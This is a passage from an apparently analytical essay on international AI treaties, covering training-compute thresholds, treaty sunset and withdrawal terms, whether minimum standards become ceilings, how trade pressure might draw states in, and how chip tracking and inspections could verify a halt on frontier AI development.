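| 10²¹ | Miotti and Wasil (proposal) | Regulation under a UN treaty |
| 10²² | Scher and colleagues (proposal) | Official approval and monitoring |
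| 10²³ | Bilge (proposal) | Development only in a joint international laboratory |
| 10²⁴ | Scher and colleagues (proposal) | Prohibition |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act (law) | Duties for models with "systemic risk" |
| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 (law) | A published safety framework, for developers with large revenues |

Any fixed limit also allows more capable systems over time. Better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. Two years from now, developers could stay under a limit of 10²⁴ and build what takes nine times as much computation today. To hold abilities steady, officials would have to divide the limit by three every year, which would bring it down to about 4 × 10²¹ after five years. Eventually developers could reach the same abilities on ordinary computers, and inspectors couldn't watch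 all of them, so the MIRI researchers also propose banning research that leads towards superintelligence.

A halt would be an odd binding rule for a hybrid design, because it would settle the most important question and leave states to write policies about the rest. But the MIRI researchers also describe a staged approach that starts with transparency and confidence-building, and a duty to file national policies could be an early stage. They concede that the political will for the full agreement does not exist.

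Villalobos and Maas also suggest prohibitions, for example on highly advanced systems that could plan over long periods or be easily and widely misused. They hope governments will agree, partly because of UN resolutions in which governments called for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. Governments could agree on those words because they didn't have to agree on which systems fail to meet them. A ban on "longer-range planning" would also have to specify how long, since current models already complete tasks that take people many hours.

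### How a floor would end

Any limit on training computation will eventually become too loose, because training methods improve, or unnecessary, because of safety research. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined earlier treaties on nuclear arms, warships, biological weapons and the environment, including the Paris Agreement. Some had a fixed term, but none stated particular criteria for ending the treaty altogether. They mostly set rules for a state that wants to leave early.

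Finke recommends applying the limits from the first day and postponing only the conditions for relaxing them. A new organisation would have five years to propose those conditions. If the parties couldn't agree on them, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. This reverses the order of the ozone treaties, in which governments first agreed to study the problem and accepted limits later. That seems right for a technology that changes within months, although developers who expected the treaty to lapse could spend the fifth year preparing to race.

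A party could also withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. The fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far took about that long, so the parties would have time to respond if a country outside the treaty began to build one. The notice period is shorter than the Paris Agreement's one year, and a government could leave between two annual filing dates. A longer period might keep members in for longer but persuade fewer countries to join.

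### Whether the floor becomes the ceiling

Villalobos and Maas acknowledge that some governments may treat a minimum as all they have to do. They reply that a minimum doesn't stop anyone from doing more, and they point to the tobacco convention, which lists measures but leaves states free to take others. The example shows that the text permits states to do more, but not whether they do.

The token game helps show when the objection matters. Without a rule, its five self-interested players contribute nothing and end with 20 tokens each. If a rule makes each contribute 5, they end with 25, so they gain even if the floor becomes a ceiling. But if goodwill would have led them to contribute 8 each, they would have ended with 28, and they are worse off if they cut their contributions to 5 because of the rule. The objection therefore depends on how much governments would do voluntarily and whether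 a rule would replace that effort. A duty to explain any weakening of a policy would make it harder for governments to drop quietly to the minimum.

The European figures are weak evidence against the objection. The national targets that now serve as floors were meant to give the Union a 20 per cent renewable share in 2020, and states plan for about 41 per cent in 2030. But those states also had a binding collective target above the floor, and clean energy had become cheaper. The figures therefore do not isolate the effect of the floor, and the objection rests mainly on argument rather than evidence.

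### Whether states would stay out

This objection has much better evidence. Few states accepted Kyoto's targets for a second round, and the United States threatened to leave the Paris talks over one verb. But those rules would have limited emissions across whole economies, so they are closer to a halt on AI development than to a duty to report accidents. Binding rules that governments already apply at home should drive away fewer members, though they would also change less.

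Villalobos and Maas, like Scholefield and colleagues, would use trade to bring states in, for example by denying market access to countries that don't meet the treaty's standards. Scholefield and colleagues cite a study which found that treaties have worked better when they concerned trade or finance and contained enforcement mechanisms. That finding is about the effects of treaties, so it doesn't show that a trade condition makes reluctant states join. Such a condition would be hardest to use against the United States, because its companies supply many of the products that other countries would have to refuse.

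A halt on AI development would depend mostly on the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably need a couple of years to catch up. They expect most other states to follow the two powers. These are informed guesses. If they are right, the main difficulty is getting the two governments to agree, one of which has told the Security Council that it rejects centralised control of AI.

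The European precedent is no help on this point, since a member state can't decline a regulation that it dislikes.

### Whether anyone could check

Anyone can look in a register and see whether a policy is there. A rule about conduct is harder to check, though how much harder depends on the rule. A government that hid an incident might escape notice unless the victim spoke up, as Hugging Face did. Outsiders could see whether an institute had published results for a model on sale, but they might not know about a model that a company used only internally.

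The MIRI researchers make verification central to their proposed agreement to halt, because neither power would trust the other. Frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, so governments would find the existing ones, track new ones and allow no cluster larger than 16 advanced chips (about $500,000 worth) outside monitored facilities. Inspectors would need physical access at first. Letting states declare their own chips wouldn't be enough, since each side would assume the other was hiding some. States would enforce the research ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, which might be feasible because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

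Scholefield and colleagues consider customs and financial records the most feasible way to track the chips, followed by remote sensing, inspections, and monitoring devices inside the chips, which still need research. Inspections have a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets inspectors visit a site that another party suspects. The reply to this objection therefore depends on experience with other technologies and on unfinished equipment.

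Stricter verification would also make the treaty harder to join, because governments would have to admit foreign inspectors to data centres that hold commercial and military secrets. Finke assumes that the parties could not switch off one another's chips. In that case, states would comply mainly to avoid damage to their reputations if others discovered a violation. The binding rules would then depend on publicity much as Paris pledges do, except that somebody would first have to find the violation.
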